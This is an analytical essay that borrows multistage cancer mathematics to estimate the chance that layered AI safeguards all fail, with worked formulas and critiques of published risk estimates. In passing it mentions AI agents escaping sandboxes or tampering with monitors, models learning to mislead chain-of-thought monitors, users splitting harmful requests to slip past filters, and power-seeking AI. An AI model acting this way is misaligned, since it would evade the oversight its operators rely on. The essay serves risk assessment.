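# Estimating the risk of AI catastrophe from the failure of several barriers, with methods from cancer research

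## The multistage theory of cancer and the layering of AI safeguards

Developers of advanced AI systems use several safeguards, so that no single fault should be enough to cause a disaster. An AI catastrophe, such as a mass-casualty attack that an AI system helped someone prepare or an AI agent's escape from its operators' control, would then require several safeguards to fail. Estimating the probability of this is similar in form to a problem that cancer researchers have worked on since the 1950s. In their theory, a human cell must go through several rare changes before it becomes malignant, and their mathematics links the chance of each change to the chance of the disease at each age. The same mathematics applies, within limits, to AI safeguards.

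A *barrier* is a safeguard that can stop a course of events on its way to catastrophe. The risk depends on whether barriers fail together as well as on how many there are. Four barriers that each fail on one occasion in ten let through one occasion in ten thousand if they fail independently, but one in ten if whatever defeats one defeats all four. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1961 accident in which an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, and a single low-voltage switch prevented the detonation. Counting barriers also leaves out how long a broken barrier goes unnoticed and how many systems are in use, since a fault too rare to worry about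 in one system may occur every week across a million of them.

### Hazard, stages and slow steps

Take a house whose cellar floods after heavy rain unless a pump clears the water. The owner installs a main pump and a reserve but never inspects either. The cellar floods when both pumps have broken and heavy rain falls.

The *hazard* is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. In this example, it is the chance that a cellar which has stayed dry so far floods this month. In a new house the hazard is close to zero, because both pumps would have to break within the same few weeks. After ten years it is much higher, because one pump may have been broken for years without anybody knowing. The hazard rises even if the pumps do not wear out and each has the same small chance of breaking every month.

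The *cumulative probability* is the chance that the cellar has flooded at least once by a given date. If the hazard stayed at 1 per cent a month, it would reach about 11 per cent after one year and about 70 per cent after ten. The monthly chances don't add up to 120 per cent over ten years, because each applies only to cellars that have stayed dry until then.

Each pump breakdown moves the house one *stage* closer to the flood. In cancer research, a stage is one of the changes a cell goes through on the way to cancer. For an AI system, it is the failure of one barrier. A step is *rate-limiting* if it is slow enough to affect how long the whole sequence takes. Pumps last for years, so their breakdowns are rate-limiting. Heavy rain comes every few weeks, so waiting for it adds almost no time.

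Suppose someone knows only the ages at which many such cellars first flooded. They could use the way the hazard rises with age to make a fair guess at how many slow steps lead to a flood.

### Hidden changes behind the death rates

Nordling (1953), in *A New Theory on the Cancer-inducing Mechanism*, used cancer death rates to estimate how many mutations it takes to turn a cell cancerous. The theory that a single mutation is enough was already decades old, and its main difficulty was explaining why cancer becomes more common with age. If one mutation were enough, Nordling argued, the cancer rate should be the same at all ages past a certain point. If it took two, the rate should rise in proportion to age, because the number of cells that already carry one mutation does. If it took three, the rate should rise with the square of age, and each further mutation adds one to the power. The male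 cancer death rates that Nordling plotted for the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Norway rose with about the sixth power of age, so that doubling the age multiplies the rate by about 64. Nordling concluded that human cancer takes about seven successive mutations in the same cell.

Nordling had grouped all cancers in men together. Armitage and Doll (1954), in *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis*, analysed 17 types separately, using deaths in England and Wales from 1950 and 1951. Death rates for nine types, including stomach, colon and pancreatic cancer, rose as a power of age, with exponents between about 5 and 6.5. The other eight, including lung, breast and cervical cancer, did not fit this pattern. There was already reason to think that the causes of these eight had changed in strength, either over a person's life, as hormones do, or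 from one generation to the next, as smoking had.

Armitage and Doll also predicted the effects of such changes in exposure. If something speeds up the earliest of seven changes for a few years in childhood, it leaves a larger stock of altered cells, and the effect is still visible at age 60. The same exposure in middle age has little effect by 60, because too little time remains for the other six changes. An exposure that speeds up the last change raises the cancer rate only while the exposure lasts.

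Two of their decisions matter for any use of the theory outside biology. First, they dropped the requirement that the changes be mutations. They wrote that the mathematics requires only that the changes be "specific and discrete" and that each stage be stable, and they assumed that the changes occur in a fixed order. Second, they rejected a rival theory, in which a tumour starts only when six or seven *different* cells that lie together have changed. That theory predicts that cancer incidence rises with the fifth or sixth power of the dose of a carcinogen, but in experiments it rose roughly in proportion to the dose. Frank (2007) notes in *Dynamics of Cancer* that the rejection was too quick, since a carcinogen may speed up only some of the changes, though molecular evidence has since favoured changes that accumulate in one line of cells.

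Armitage and Doll did not claim to have proved that there are seven stages. Fewer stages would give the same curve if one of the changes became more frequent with age, and deaths from some different diseases, such as coronary thrombosis and gastric ulcer, climb similarly. Frank objects more generally that many models can fit the same curve, so a good fit is weak support for any one of them. Frank is persuaded instead by a comparison between two groups of people who should differ by exactly one stage.

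Alfred Knudson made that comparison in 1971 with 48 cases of retinoblastoma, a childhood tumour of the retina. He proposed that the tumour takes two events, or "hits", and that children who inherit a predisposition to it are born with the first. *The ninth Gordon Hamilton-Fairley memorial lecture. Hereditary cancers* (1989) sets out the evidence. Among children with tumours in both eyes, who carry the inherited mutation, the share not yet diagnosed fell with age along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as expected if one random event occurs at a steady rate. Cases with a tumour in one eye, which are mostly not hereditary, followed a curve that fits two events.

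According to *Theoretical Study of Retinoblastoma in the Hereditary and Non-hereditary Processes* (2025), the retina grows to roughly a million cells. In a child who inherits the mutation, every one of these cells starts with the first hit, so a second hit in any of them can start a tumour. Carriers had three tumours on average. If tumours occur at random, about one carrier in twenty should have none, and such carriers do exist, though they are rare.

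David Ashley published a similar comparison for colon cancer two years before Knudson, with a similar result, but few people cite it. Knudson's became famous because geneticists later found the gene. *The RB1 Story* (2019) recounts how another researcher proposed that the two hits were the loss of both copies of one gene, and how studies of patients missing pieces of chromosome 13 led geneticists to its location. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Second hit impels oncogenesis of retinoblastoma*, present retinal tissue grown from patients' stem cells as direct evidence for the second hit.

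Many researchers thought ordinary mutation was too slow to explain cancers that seem to need more than two changes. Later models therefore included the multiplication of cells that have passed some of the stages (*clonal expansion*), which increases the number of cells in which the next change can occur.

### Defence in depth

Layered protection in engineering has a different origin. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) history page *defense in depth* traces the phrase "defence in depth" to the First World War, when the French and German armies dug deep systems of trenches so that an enemy who broke through the front line would meet another. According to the NRC's definition, *Defense in depth*, the term in nuclear safety means using several independent and redundant layers without relying exclusively on any one of them, however robust it is.

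Redundancy means having more than one component for the same job, and the NRC (2016) gave the example of several pumps in place of one. Ee and colleagues take two further principles from nuclear practice. Independence means that one event cannot overcome several layers, and diversity of design means that a hidden flaw in one make of equipment leaves the others working. The cellar owner's two pumps provide redundancy, but if both run on mains power, the storm that brings the water can also cut the power, and the second pump then helps very little.

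The usual illustration is a stack of Swiss cheese slices, which the psychologist James Reason made popular. Each slice is a barrier and each hole is a weakness in it. An accident can happen only when holes line up through the whole stack. In Reason's account, as Ee and colleagues summarise it, one "active" failure sets off the disaster, and several "latent" failures are already present. The reserve pump that broke three years ago is a latent failure. The picture gives no way to work out how fast the holes open or how the danger grows while nobody closes them, which are the questions the multistage theory addresses.

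AI developers have adopted the idea under its old name. According to the second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), they combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the damage when one safeguard fails. The second full edition of the report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, includes its own Swiss cheese diagram and describes the layers.

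Someone who wants an AI system's help with a biological weapon faces several layers of safeguards. First, the developer may vet customers before they can use a model, and may close accounts. A filter then screens the request. The model is trained to refuse such requests, and the developer may have removed dangerous material from the training data. Another filter screens the answer. The developer also monitors for patterns of misuse over many exchanges. Outside the developer's control, companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders.

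For an AI agent, which acts on a computer by itself, other barriers matter more. Operators can confine it to a *sandbox*, a closed environment that prevents it from affecting anything outside. They can use software to scan its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, for signs of a harmful plan. They can require a person to approve certain actions. If these barriers all fail, incident response teams elsewhere may still contain the damage.

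Each of these safeguards has known weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that one project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. A model that developers train to show a harmless chain of thought can learn to mislead the monitor. Human reviewers trust automated systems more than they should and are often too slow. There is little evidence of how well most of the outside measures work against AI risks.

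In 2025 twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. The frameworks attach safeguards to levels of capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, requires security controls and safeguards at its "High" level and a halt to development at "Critical" until those controls meet a stricter standard. Bengio and colleagues point out that such frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk. The frameworks describe which barriers a company intends to have, but they mostly omit how often those barriers fail, singly or together, which directly affects the size of the risk.

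### Where cancer and AI safeguards correspond

The table pairs parts of the cancer model with parts of an AI system. This analogy does not appear in any of these sources, and some of the matches are weak. A *deployment* here means one AI installation with its own set of barriers.

| In cancer | Around AI systems | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | Deployment | A user can split one harmful task across several deployments |
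| Mutation or other stable change | Failure of a barrier | **Weakest match:** people repair barriers, and attackers pick their targets |
| Size of the tissue | Number of deployments | Deployments of one model share its flaws, so they are not separate trials |
| Clone of altered cells | Copied system | A developer can fix the copies it hosts, but not the copies people have downloaded |

The second row is the weakest because the theory depends on it most. Armitage and Doll's model requires each stage to be stable. A filter that misses one request and catches the next has not passed a stage in this sense, and a model that counts it as a passed stage will overstate the danger. A monitor that somebody switched off and nobody has checked since does fit. The analogy therefore works best for *lasting failures*, which persist until someone finds and repairs them. Even for these, the cancer model on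 its own would underestimate the risk from a capable attacker, who looks for the deployment whose other barriers are already down, because mutations do not occur preferentially in cells that are one change short of cancer.

The first row returns to the dispute over whether the changes must accumulate in one cell. Bengio and colleagues describe users who break a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations. Each deployment involved may show only a small failure, or none its operator would recognise, so a calculation that counts only cases where all the barriers of one deployment fail will miss this one.

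The comparison in the last row is surprisingly close, at least for models whose *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Nobody can recall such a model, and developers who build on it inherit its flaws. A flaw in the original is present in every copy from the first day, just as the first hit in Knudson's inherited cases is present in every cell of the child's retina, so each copy has one fewer barrier left to fail.

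Webster (2019), in *Multi-stage models for the failure of complex systems*, had already applied the cancer model outside medicine. Webster treats cancer as one case of a complex system that can fail by several *routes*, each a particular set or sequence of failures. The steps on a route may have to come in a fixed order, as Armitage and Doll assumed, or may come in any order. While failures are rare, the two versions predict much the same rise of risk with time, which makes the model easier to apply to AI safeguards, since they need not fail in sequence. If the routes are independent, the hazard of the whole system is the sum of their hazards. Webster extends the method to cascading disasters, in which one event makes the next more likely, as when a wildfire strips a hillside and raises the risk of a mudslide. The method needs changes where one route blocks another, or where conditions shift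 while the failures accumulate, as they constantly do for AI safeguards.

The uses Webster suggests include engineering, project management and disaster risk, but not AI. No published study appears to fit a multistage cancer model to AI catastrophe. Such a study would also lack the kind of data Armitage and Doll had. They plotted only cancers that had killed more than a thousand men or a thousand women in each of two years, and there is no comparable series of AI catastrophes to fit a curve to.

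## Deciding what counts as a barrier

To estimate the chance that a set of AI safeguards all fail, an assessor must first decide which safeguards belong in the set. The assessor specifies the catastrophe, then the deployment at risk, then the routes from that deployment to the catastrophe, and finally the barriers on each route. Each choice after the first depends on the one before it.

### From the catastrophe back to the barriers

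The first step is to define the catastrophe, because a barrier that matters for one catastrophe may be irrelevant to another. Definitions differ widely. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, counts human extinction, a drastic and very long fall in population, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, over a period of a few thousand years. It excludes a world in which AI systems hold political power but people keep a good deal of personal freedom. Vredenburgh, a critic of the article, thinks futures in which people survive but live badly, perhaps after a slow decline with no single disaster, also deserve attention. A safety team at an AI company may care about something narrower, such as an attack that kills a thousand people within five years.

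The thing at risk can also be a single deployment, such as a hospital's use of an AI agent to order supplies. The hospital's rule that a manager must approve large orders belongs only to that deployment, but the developer's filter also serves thousands of other customers, so if it breaks, that counts as one failure, not thousands. Many published estimates skip the choice of unit and treat the whole world as the thing at risk. They produce a probability for the world, so it would be a mistake to multiply it by the number of deployments.

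The same deployment can lead to disaster by several routes. Someone might trick the hospital's agent into helping with a biological weapon, or the agent might escape its sandbox unprompted. Screening by DNA companies is a barrier on the weapon route but not against an escape, and the sandbox doesn't stop a person who only wants written instructions. An assessor who multiplies the failure rates of all the safeguards therefore underestimates the risk from each route, because some of those safeguards don't apply to it.

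### Splitting one barrier into two

Even on a single route, the number of barriers depends on how the assessor describes them. Say that the manager at the hospital lets through one harmful order in ten. An assessor could count this as one barrier with a failure rate of 10 per cent, or as two, because the manager must first skip the details and then approve the order. If the manager skips the details 20 per cent of the time and approves half of those orders, the combined failure rate is still 10 per cent. But an assessor who counts two barriers and gives each a failure rate of 10 per cent will get a combined rate of 1 per cent, which is a tenth of the actual rate.

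Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, calls this kind of mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. The standard example, in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast from August 2015 by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance at each, and concluded that he had about a 2 per cent chance overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but his chance on prediction markets was 75 per cent.

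Several errors can combine to make the estimate too low. The probability of each stage should assume that all the earlier stages have happened, but people find it hard to imagine how much their own views would have changed by then. A stage may turn out to be unnecessary, as when Trump won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that was Silver's sixth stage. People also avoid probabilities close to 100 per cent, so every extra stage pulls the product down. Sceptics who want a low number and companies that want their safeguards to look strong both have a reason to list more stages. Yudkowsky advises giving up the method altogether.

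### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives an estimate of this form for the chance that by 2070 humanity permanently loses power to AI systems that seek it for themselves. In 2023 the company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events, how likely they thought Carlsmith's premises were. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives their combined answers. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

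| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents that are highly capable, make plans and understand power become feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
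| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The products depend heavily on which outcome counts as the catastrophe. On the superforecasters' numbers, a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI is fifty times as likely as the full sequence. Readers can also replace one number in the table and keep the rest. AI has advanced so far since 2021 that 65 per cent for the first premise now looks low. Changing it to 100 per cent would raise Carlsmith's overall estimate from 5.1 to 7.9 per cent. He had already raised that estimate above 10 per cent by May 2022.

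Carlsmith expected to be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy. He restated the argument with fewer premises, and again in terms of things going well, and tried to keep his numbers consistent across the versions. He also pointed out that some outcomes do require many things to be true, that squeezing an argument into few premises can hide how much it requires, and that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better. He accepted the objection that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, for instance if somebody built such systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He therefore called his figure a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two.

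The superforecasters' answers offer a rough test. They gave the whole sequence a probability of 1 per cent, about five times the product of their answers to the separate premises. The fallacy would produce a gap like that, but so could the use of medians, because multiplying a group's median answers doesn't generally give the median of its members' own products.

Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, used three premises and got 77 per cent, which he suspected was still too low because of the fallacy. The number of premises can explain only part of the difference from Carlsmith's 5 per cent. Six premises at 61 per cent each give 5 per cent, and three would give 23 per cent. Soares attributed the gap to real disagreement about AI.

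The same reluctance to write 99 per cent can also inflate the estimated risk. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to a framing in which humanity only has to avoid catastrophe, because humanity needs to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Someone who adopted the review's framing might list ten things that have to go right, give each a 90 per cent chance, and conclude that the chance of safety is only 35 per cent.

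If the assessor gets the conditional probabilities right, splitting a barrier doesn't change the product. Getting them right is the hard part, and cancer research has a rule that helps with some of them.

### Why fast steps hardly count

Biologists can find far more changes in a tumour than the age curves suggest. Ritter, Wilson and colleagues (2003), in *The multistage model of cancer development*, mention a report of 11,000 alterations in colon cancers, while the curves point to four to eight slow stages. They attribute this difference to most of the alterations happening quickly. They prove that a stage much faster than the others hardly affects the rate of cancer at each age, wherever it comes in the order. The relevant count for timing is therefore the number of rate-limiting steps.

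Take a route with two steps. A monitor has to stop working, which takes ten years on average, and then an operator has to give the agent a risky permission, which takes a week on average because operators do it all the time. If each step has a constant chance per unit of time, the chance that both have happened by time *t* is

P(t) = 1 − [b·exp(−at) − a·exp(−bt)] / (b − a)

where *a* is the rate of the slow step (0.1 a year) and *b* the rate of the fast one (52 a year). This follows from the two-stage formula that Ritter and colleagues give.

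| Steps on the route | Chance of completion within 1 year | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year step alone | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| Ten-year step, then one-week step | 9.3% | 63.1% |
| Two ten-year steps | 0.5% | 26.4% |

The permission step barely reduces the risk. Once the monitor is down, somebody is nearly certain to grant the permission within the year, so the assessor is multiplying by a number close to one. An assessor who treated the step as a second barrier as reliable as the monitor would report a first-year risk of 0.5 per cent instead of the correct 9.3 per cent.

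A step can drop out even if it isn't quite so fast. In an example with three slow stages and two fast ones, Ritter and colleagues found that the fast stages changed the result by only a few per cent once they were fifty times as fast as the slow ones. They conclude that prevention should work on the slow stages. At the hospital, making operators take two weeks over the permission would achieve very little, but making it so hard to get that it took ten years would add a real barrier.

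Whether a step is fast depends on the period considered. During the first week, the permission step cuts the chance of completion from 0.19 per cent to 0.07 per cent, a large reduction. The rule also applies only to steps that will eventually happen. Carlsmith's sixth premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, is either true or false, and waiting will not change that. Such premises still need a probability, but the cancer model does not help us choose one.

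### Failures that last and failures that pass

Some failures last, such as when a monitor stays off until somebody repairs it. These failures accumulate like the changes in a cell, which Ritter and colleagues assume to be "sudden and irreversible". A filter's occasional misses do not accumulate, because the filter checks each new prompt separately.

Suppose a deployment receives 100 dangerous prompts a year and its filter misses one in a thousand, so one gets through every ten years on average. A monitor behind the filter catches everything while it is on, but it shuts off unnoticed after ten years on average. The hazard is zero on the first day, about 0.9 per cent a year after one year, and about 3.3 per cent a year after five. It rises because the monitor is more and more likely to be off, even though the filter works as well as it did at the start. If a second filter replaces the monitor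 and also misses one prompt in a thousand, independently of the first, the hazard is 0.01 per cent a year for as long as the system runs.

Barriers that every request must pass anew count together as a single stage, which occurs when one request gets past them all. An assessor who counted five such barriers as five stages would wrongly predict a steep rise in risk over the years. Published estimates of AI risk do not appear to make this distinction, which follows from the assumptions of the cancer model.

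Some failures are hard to classify. If the filter misses one prompt in a thousand, it may be missing at random, or one wording in a thousand may get through every time. In the second case, anyone who finds such a wording has found a lasting failure, even though the filter still stops everything else. Sending the missed prompts again would show which it is.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues ask what could save humanity from AI. They describe four layers of safety, which they draw as slices of Swiss cheese. Under *technical plateau*, AI never becomes extremely powerful because the science is too hard. Under *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. Under *alignment*, powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. Under *oversight*, people reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy humanity. Humanity survives if any one layer works,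 so the chance of destruction is the chance that all four fail. Each layer's chance of failure is estimated on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed.

The answer depends heavily on what goes in. Someone who gives each layer a 90 per cent chance of success gets a chance of destruction of one in ten thousand. At 50 per cent each it is 6.25 per cent, and at 10 per cent each it is 66. A person with most faith in alignment, who assigns 10, 20, 50 and 40 per cent in the order above, gets 21.6. For someone whose estimates for every layer lie between 5 and 25 per cent, the total lies between 32 and 81 per cent. (The preprint has 24 for the lower figure, but 0.75 to the fourth power is 0.32.)

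Cappelen and colleagues conclude from this that the risk is at least 5 per cent on any moderate view. Even if the two plateaus together have an 80 per cent chance of saving humanity, alignment and oversight must succeed in more than three quarters of the remaining cases to keep the risk below 5 per cent. The inference is valid, but the conclusion depends on their view that nobody should be very confident in any of the layers.

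Most of these layers are not barriers in the engineering sense. For example, people don't install a technical plateau, and it can't break down on a particular day. The model does not include rates or time, so it cannot be used to tell whether the danger rises or falls over time.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, points out another difference from the ordinary Swiss cheese model. Its layers work at the same time and independently, as border closures and hand-washing did during the Covid pandemic. In the survival model, a layer comes into play only when the earlier ones have failed, and their failure may already have weakened it. For example, the best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned.

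Grossi accepts the formula but disputes the even 50 per cent. Suppose half the chance of successful oversight comes from methods that need aligned AI. If alignment has failed, the chance of successful oversight falls from 50 per cent to 25, and the total risk rises from 6.25 per cent to 9.4. That is an increase of a half, though Grossi's article calls it roughly a third. With a third type of oversight, which depends on a research ban, the total becomes 10.4 per cent. These figures change with the number of types the assessor happens to distinguish, which is the weakness Yudkowsky complained of. Grossi concedes that the principle behind them, giving equal weight to options one knows nothing about, is controversial.

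The argument about unknown layers is stronger. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that one could add a layer for "other survival stories". If that layer has a 50 per cent chance of failing, it halves the total risk to 3.1 per cent. If it actually contains four separate stories, each with a 50 per cent chance of failing, the total drops to 0.39 per cent, and nobody knows how many stories there are. Grossi adds that trying to secure one layer can weaken another. A ban might cut off research on controlling AI, which would leave oversight less prepared if someone built a powerful system anyway.

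In a later article, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered four other commentaries, but not Grossi's. Rory Svarc had defended alignment by pointing out that states with conflicting goals do not inevitably destroy each other. The three replied that deterrence between states requires roughly comparable power, which humans might not have against a superintelligent AI. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred had suggested that anger over lost jobs could lead to a ban. The three replied that such anger has historically delayed automation more than it has stopped it, and that a ban in Europe might change nothing in the United States or China. Both exchanges concern how likely a layer on the list is to hold, whereas the next critic asked what the list leaves out.

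### Routes missing from the list

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung describes a future with many superhuman AI systems, none of which can take over because the others would stop it. This fits none of the four layers well. An assessor who hasn't thought of it will overestimate the risk, and adding a catch-all category doesn't solve this, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they have never considered. Cappelen and colleagues were willing to add this future as a fifth layer and agreed that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, but they doubted that the bound is much too high. They argued that someone who lists the obvious reasons why a friend might miss a party will seldom overlook the real one. But people know from experience why their friends miss parties, and they have no such experience with extremely powerful AI.

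Leaving out a route makes the estimated total hazard too low, the opposite of leaving out a barrier, because the hazards of independent routes add. Suppose an assessor studies one route with a hazard of 0.01 per cent a year and overlooks another with a hazard of 1 per cent. The true total is 1.01 per cent a year, about a hundred times the estimate. If the developer then adds a barrier that cuts the known route's hazard to a tenth, the true total falls only to 1.001 per cent.

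Dung proposes using both methods together. Adding the probabilities of the known routes to catastrophe gives a lower bound, and multiplying the probabilities that each known way to survive fails gives an upper bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong. The method works only if the individual probabilities are about right and both estimates concern the same event. Carlsmith's 5 per cent and the 6.25 per cent from four layers with even chances of failing do not bound a single risk, because the first is for power-seeking AI by 2070 and the second is for any destruction by AI over several thousand years.

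### Checking someone else's list

1. Find the catastrophe, the period and the deployment. If the author hasn't stated them, the final number has no definite meaning.
2. Ask which routes each barrier blocks, then look for a route that goes round most of them. A user who spreads a harmful task over several deployments is easy to overlook.
3. Strike out anything that isn't a safeguard, such as a hope that the science will prove too hard. It may deserve a probability, but it is not a barrier that can fail.
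4. Merge two neighbouring barriers and estimate the pair directly. If the result is far above the product of the separate figures, the author probably forgot to assume that the earlier barrier had already failed.
5. Ask how long each barrier would last once the ones before it were down. If the answer is a week and the estimate covers ten years, leave it out of the count.
6. Find out who would notice a failure, and how soon. Count as separate stages only the failures that would last, and combine the filters that each request tests afresh into one step.
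7. Mark any barriers that a single event could defeat together, because their failure rates can't simply be multiplied.
8. Redo the arithmetic. Cappelen and colleagues and Grossi both printed a wrong percentage.

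## Computing the risk when barriers fail independently

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 hospitals each use an AI agent to order supplies. Each deployment has four barriers of its own: a sandbox, a monitor, a rule that a person must approve risky actions, and an automatic shut-off. Each barrier fails at a rate of 0.02 a year, so it lasts 50 years on average, and it never recovers. The four fail independently and in any order. A catastrophe happens as soon as all four have failed in the same hospital. This assumes that any remaining steps on the route to catastrophe are fast.

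Under these assumptions, the chance of at least one catastrophe among the 1,000 hospitals is about 0.015 per cent in the first year, 8 per cent within five years and 66 per cent within ten. These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured failure rates for AI safeguards. They also leave out any single cause that defeats several barriers together, which could make the risk much higher. But the steep rise follows from the mathematics that Armitage and Doll worked out for cancer, and does not depend on the particular numbers.

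### The Armitage–Doll formula, step by step

Armitage and Doll put a short proof in the appendix to their 1954 paper. Translated from cells to barriers, it runs as follows.

1. A barrier that fails at a constant rate *u* has failed by time *t* with probability 1 − exp(−ut). If *ut* is small, this is very nearly *ut*. After one year, for example, a barrier in the hospitals has failed with probability 1.98 per cent, and *ut* is 2 per cent.
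2. Suppose a deployment has *k* barriers with rates u₁ to uₖ. Ignoring the order, the chance that all of them except the last have failed by time *t* is the product of their separate chances, u₁·u₂···uₖ₋₁·t^(k−1).
3. Those k−1 failures could have come in (k−1)! different orders, where 3!, for example, means 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. Each failure is equally likely to fall at any moment up to *t*, so all the orders are equally likely. If only one order leads to catastrophe, its probability is the product from step 2 divided by (k−1)!.
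4. The last barrier then fails during the next short interval *dt* with probability uₖ·dt.
5. With *N* deployments there are *N* places where this can happen, so the total is *N* times as large.

Dividing by *dt* gives the hazard:

hazard ≈ N·u₁·u₂···uₖ·t^(k−1) / (k−1)!

In the original cancer model, *N* is the average number of lines of cells in a person that could turn cancerous. Each slow step before the last adds one factor of *t* to the hazard, so Nordling inferred seven mutations from a death rate that rose with the sixth power of age. With four barriers, the hazard rises with the cube of time.

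### Fixed order or any order

The hospitals' barriers can fail in any order. Any of the *k* barriers may be the last to fail, and the others may fail in any of (k−1)! orders before it, so k! orders end in catastrophe instead of one. The hazard is therefore k! times as large:

hazard ≈ N·k·u₁·u₂···uₖ·t^(k−1)

The hazard for failures in any order has the same power of *t* as Armitage and Doll's, but the constant in front differs by a factor of k!, which is 24 for four barriers. Webster describes the two hazards as the same. The difference hardly matters when fitting a curve to cancer deaths, because the mutation rates are unknown and the fitted constant includes the 24. But an assessor who measures how often barriers fail and puts those rates into the wrong formula will get a hazard that is wrong by a factor of 24.

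A fixed order makes sense when each barrier is exposed only after the one before it has gone, as when an agent has to get out of its sandbox before it can tamper with the monitor. For equal rates, Frank gives the exact chance that one deployment has passed all *k* steps:

P(t) = 1 − exp(−ut)·[1 + ut + (ut)²/2! + … + (ut)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

If the hospitals' barriers could fail only in a fixed order, the ten-year risk would be 5.5 per cent instead of 66 per cent. Steps with different rates also have an exact solution, which Moolgavkar published in 1978 and Webster derives by a shorter method. The formula for the monitor and the risky permission is the two-step case of that solution.

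### The exact risk for the 1,000 hospitals

When the order doesn't matter, the exact formula is simpler. One barrier has failed by time *t* with probability 1 − exp(−ut), and *k* independent barriers with equal rates have all failed with probability

P(t) = (1 − exp(−ut))^k

If *P* is the chance of a catastrophe in one deployment, the chance of at least one among *N* deployments is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*N*. At ten years, *ut* is 0.2, so each barrier has failed with probability 0.181. The chance that all four have failed at a given hospital, *P*, is 0.181^4, or 0.00108. Across 1,000 hospitals, the expected number of catastrophes is 1.08, and the chance of at least one is 66 per cent.

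| Time | Expected catastrophes, short formula N(ut)⁴ | Expected catastrophes, exact | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.00016 | 0.00015 | 0.015% |
| 5 years | 0.10 | 0.082 | 7.9% |
| 10 years | 1.6 | 1.08 | 66% |
| 20 years | 25.6 | 11.8 | over 99.9% |

The short formula comes from adding up the approximate hazard over time. Its result is 4 per cent too high after one year, 22 per cent after five and 48 per cent after ten. Armitage and Doll stated that the formula requires *ut* to be small for every step. They could assume this for human cancer, but it stops holding within a few years for a barrier that fails once in ten years. The short formula also gives an expected number, which can exceed one (1.6, for example) and is close to a probability only while it is well below one.

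Unequal rates cause another error. The short formula depends only on the product of the rates, so it gives the same answer for four barriers that each fail at a rate of 0.02 a year as for barriers with rates of 0.005, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.08. The exact ten-year risk in the second case is 59 per cent, not 66, because the weakest barrier is more likely than not to have failed by then and can add little more to the rise in risk.

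The approximation stays accurate for longer than one might expect in a large fleet. Frank points out that when many lines of cells run in parallel, cancer stays uncommon only if each line progresses slowly, so most lines are still in their early stages when the first tumour appears. Similarly, the chance of a catastrophe in at least one hospital reaches 50 per cent after 8.9 years, when only about one barrier in six has failed. A single hospital would take 92 years to reach the same chance.

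### How a fleet ages when its barriers do not

Like the cellar pumps, these barriers do not wear out, yet the fleet's annual hazard rises from 0.06 per cent after one year to 6.2 per cent after five and 39 per cent after ten. In *The Quest for the General Theory of Aging and Longevity*, Gavrilov and Gavrilova (2018) use the same formula, in its exact form, to explain how living bodies can age although their atoms do not, and they attribute ageing to the gradual loss of spare parts.

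The next table shows how many of the 1,000 hospitals would have lost each number of barriers, on average.

| Barriers down | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 923 | 670 | 449 |
| One | 75 | 282 | 398 |
| Two | 2.3 | 44 | 132 |
| Three | 0.03 | 3.1 | 19.5 |
| Four | 0.0002 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

Almost all the immediate danger comes from hospitals where three barriers have failed. After five years there are about three of them, and each loses its last barrier at a rate of 2 per cent a year, which gives the 6.2 per cent. After ten years there are between 19 and 20, which gives the 39 per cent.

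The hazard for a single deployment eventually stops rising. Gavrilov and Gavrilova show that it approaches the failure rate of one part, because a system that has survived for very long probably has only one working part left. For each hospital this limit is 2 per cent a year, so a fleet of 1,000 hospitals at the limit would still have 20 catastrophes a year.

### Why a clean early record says little

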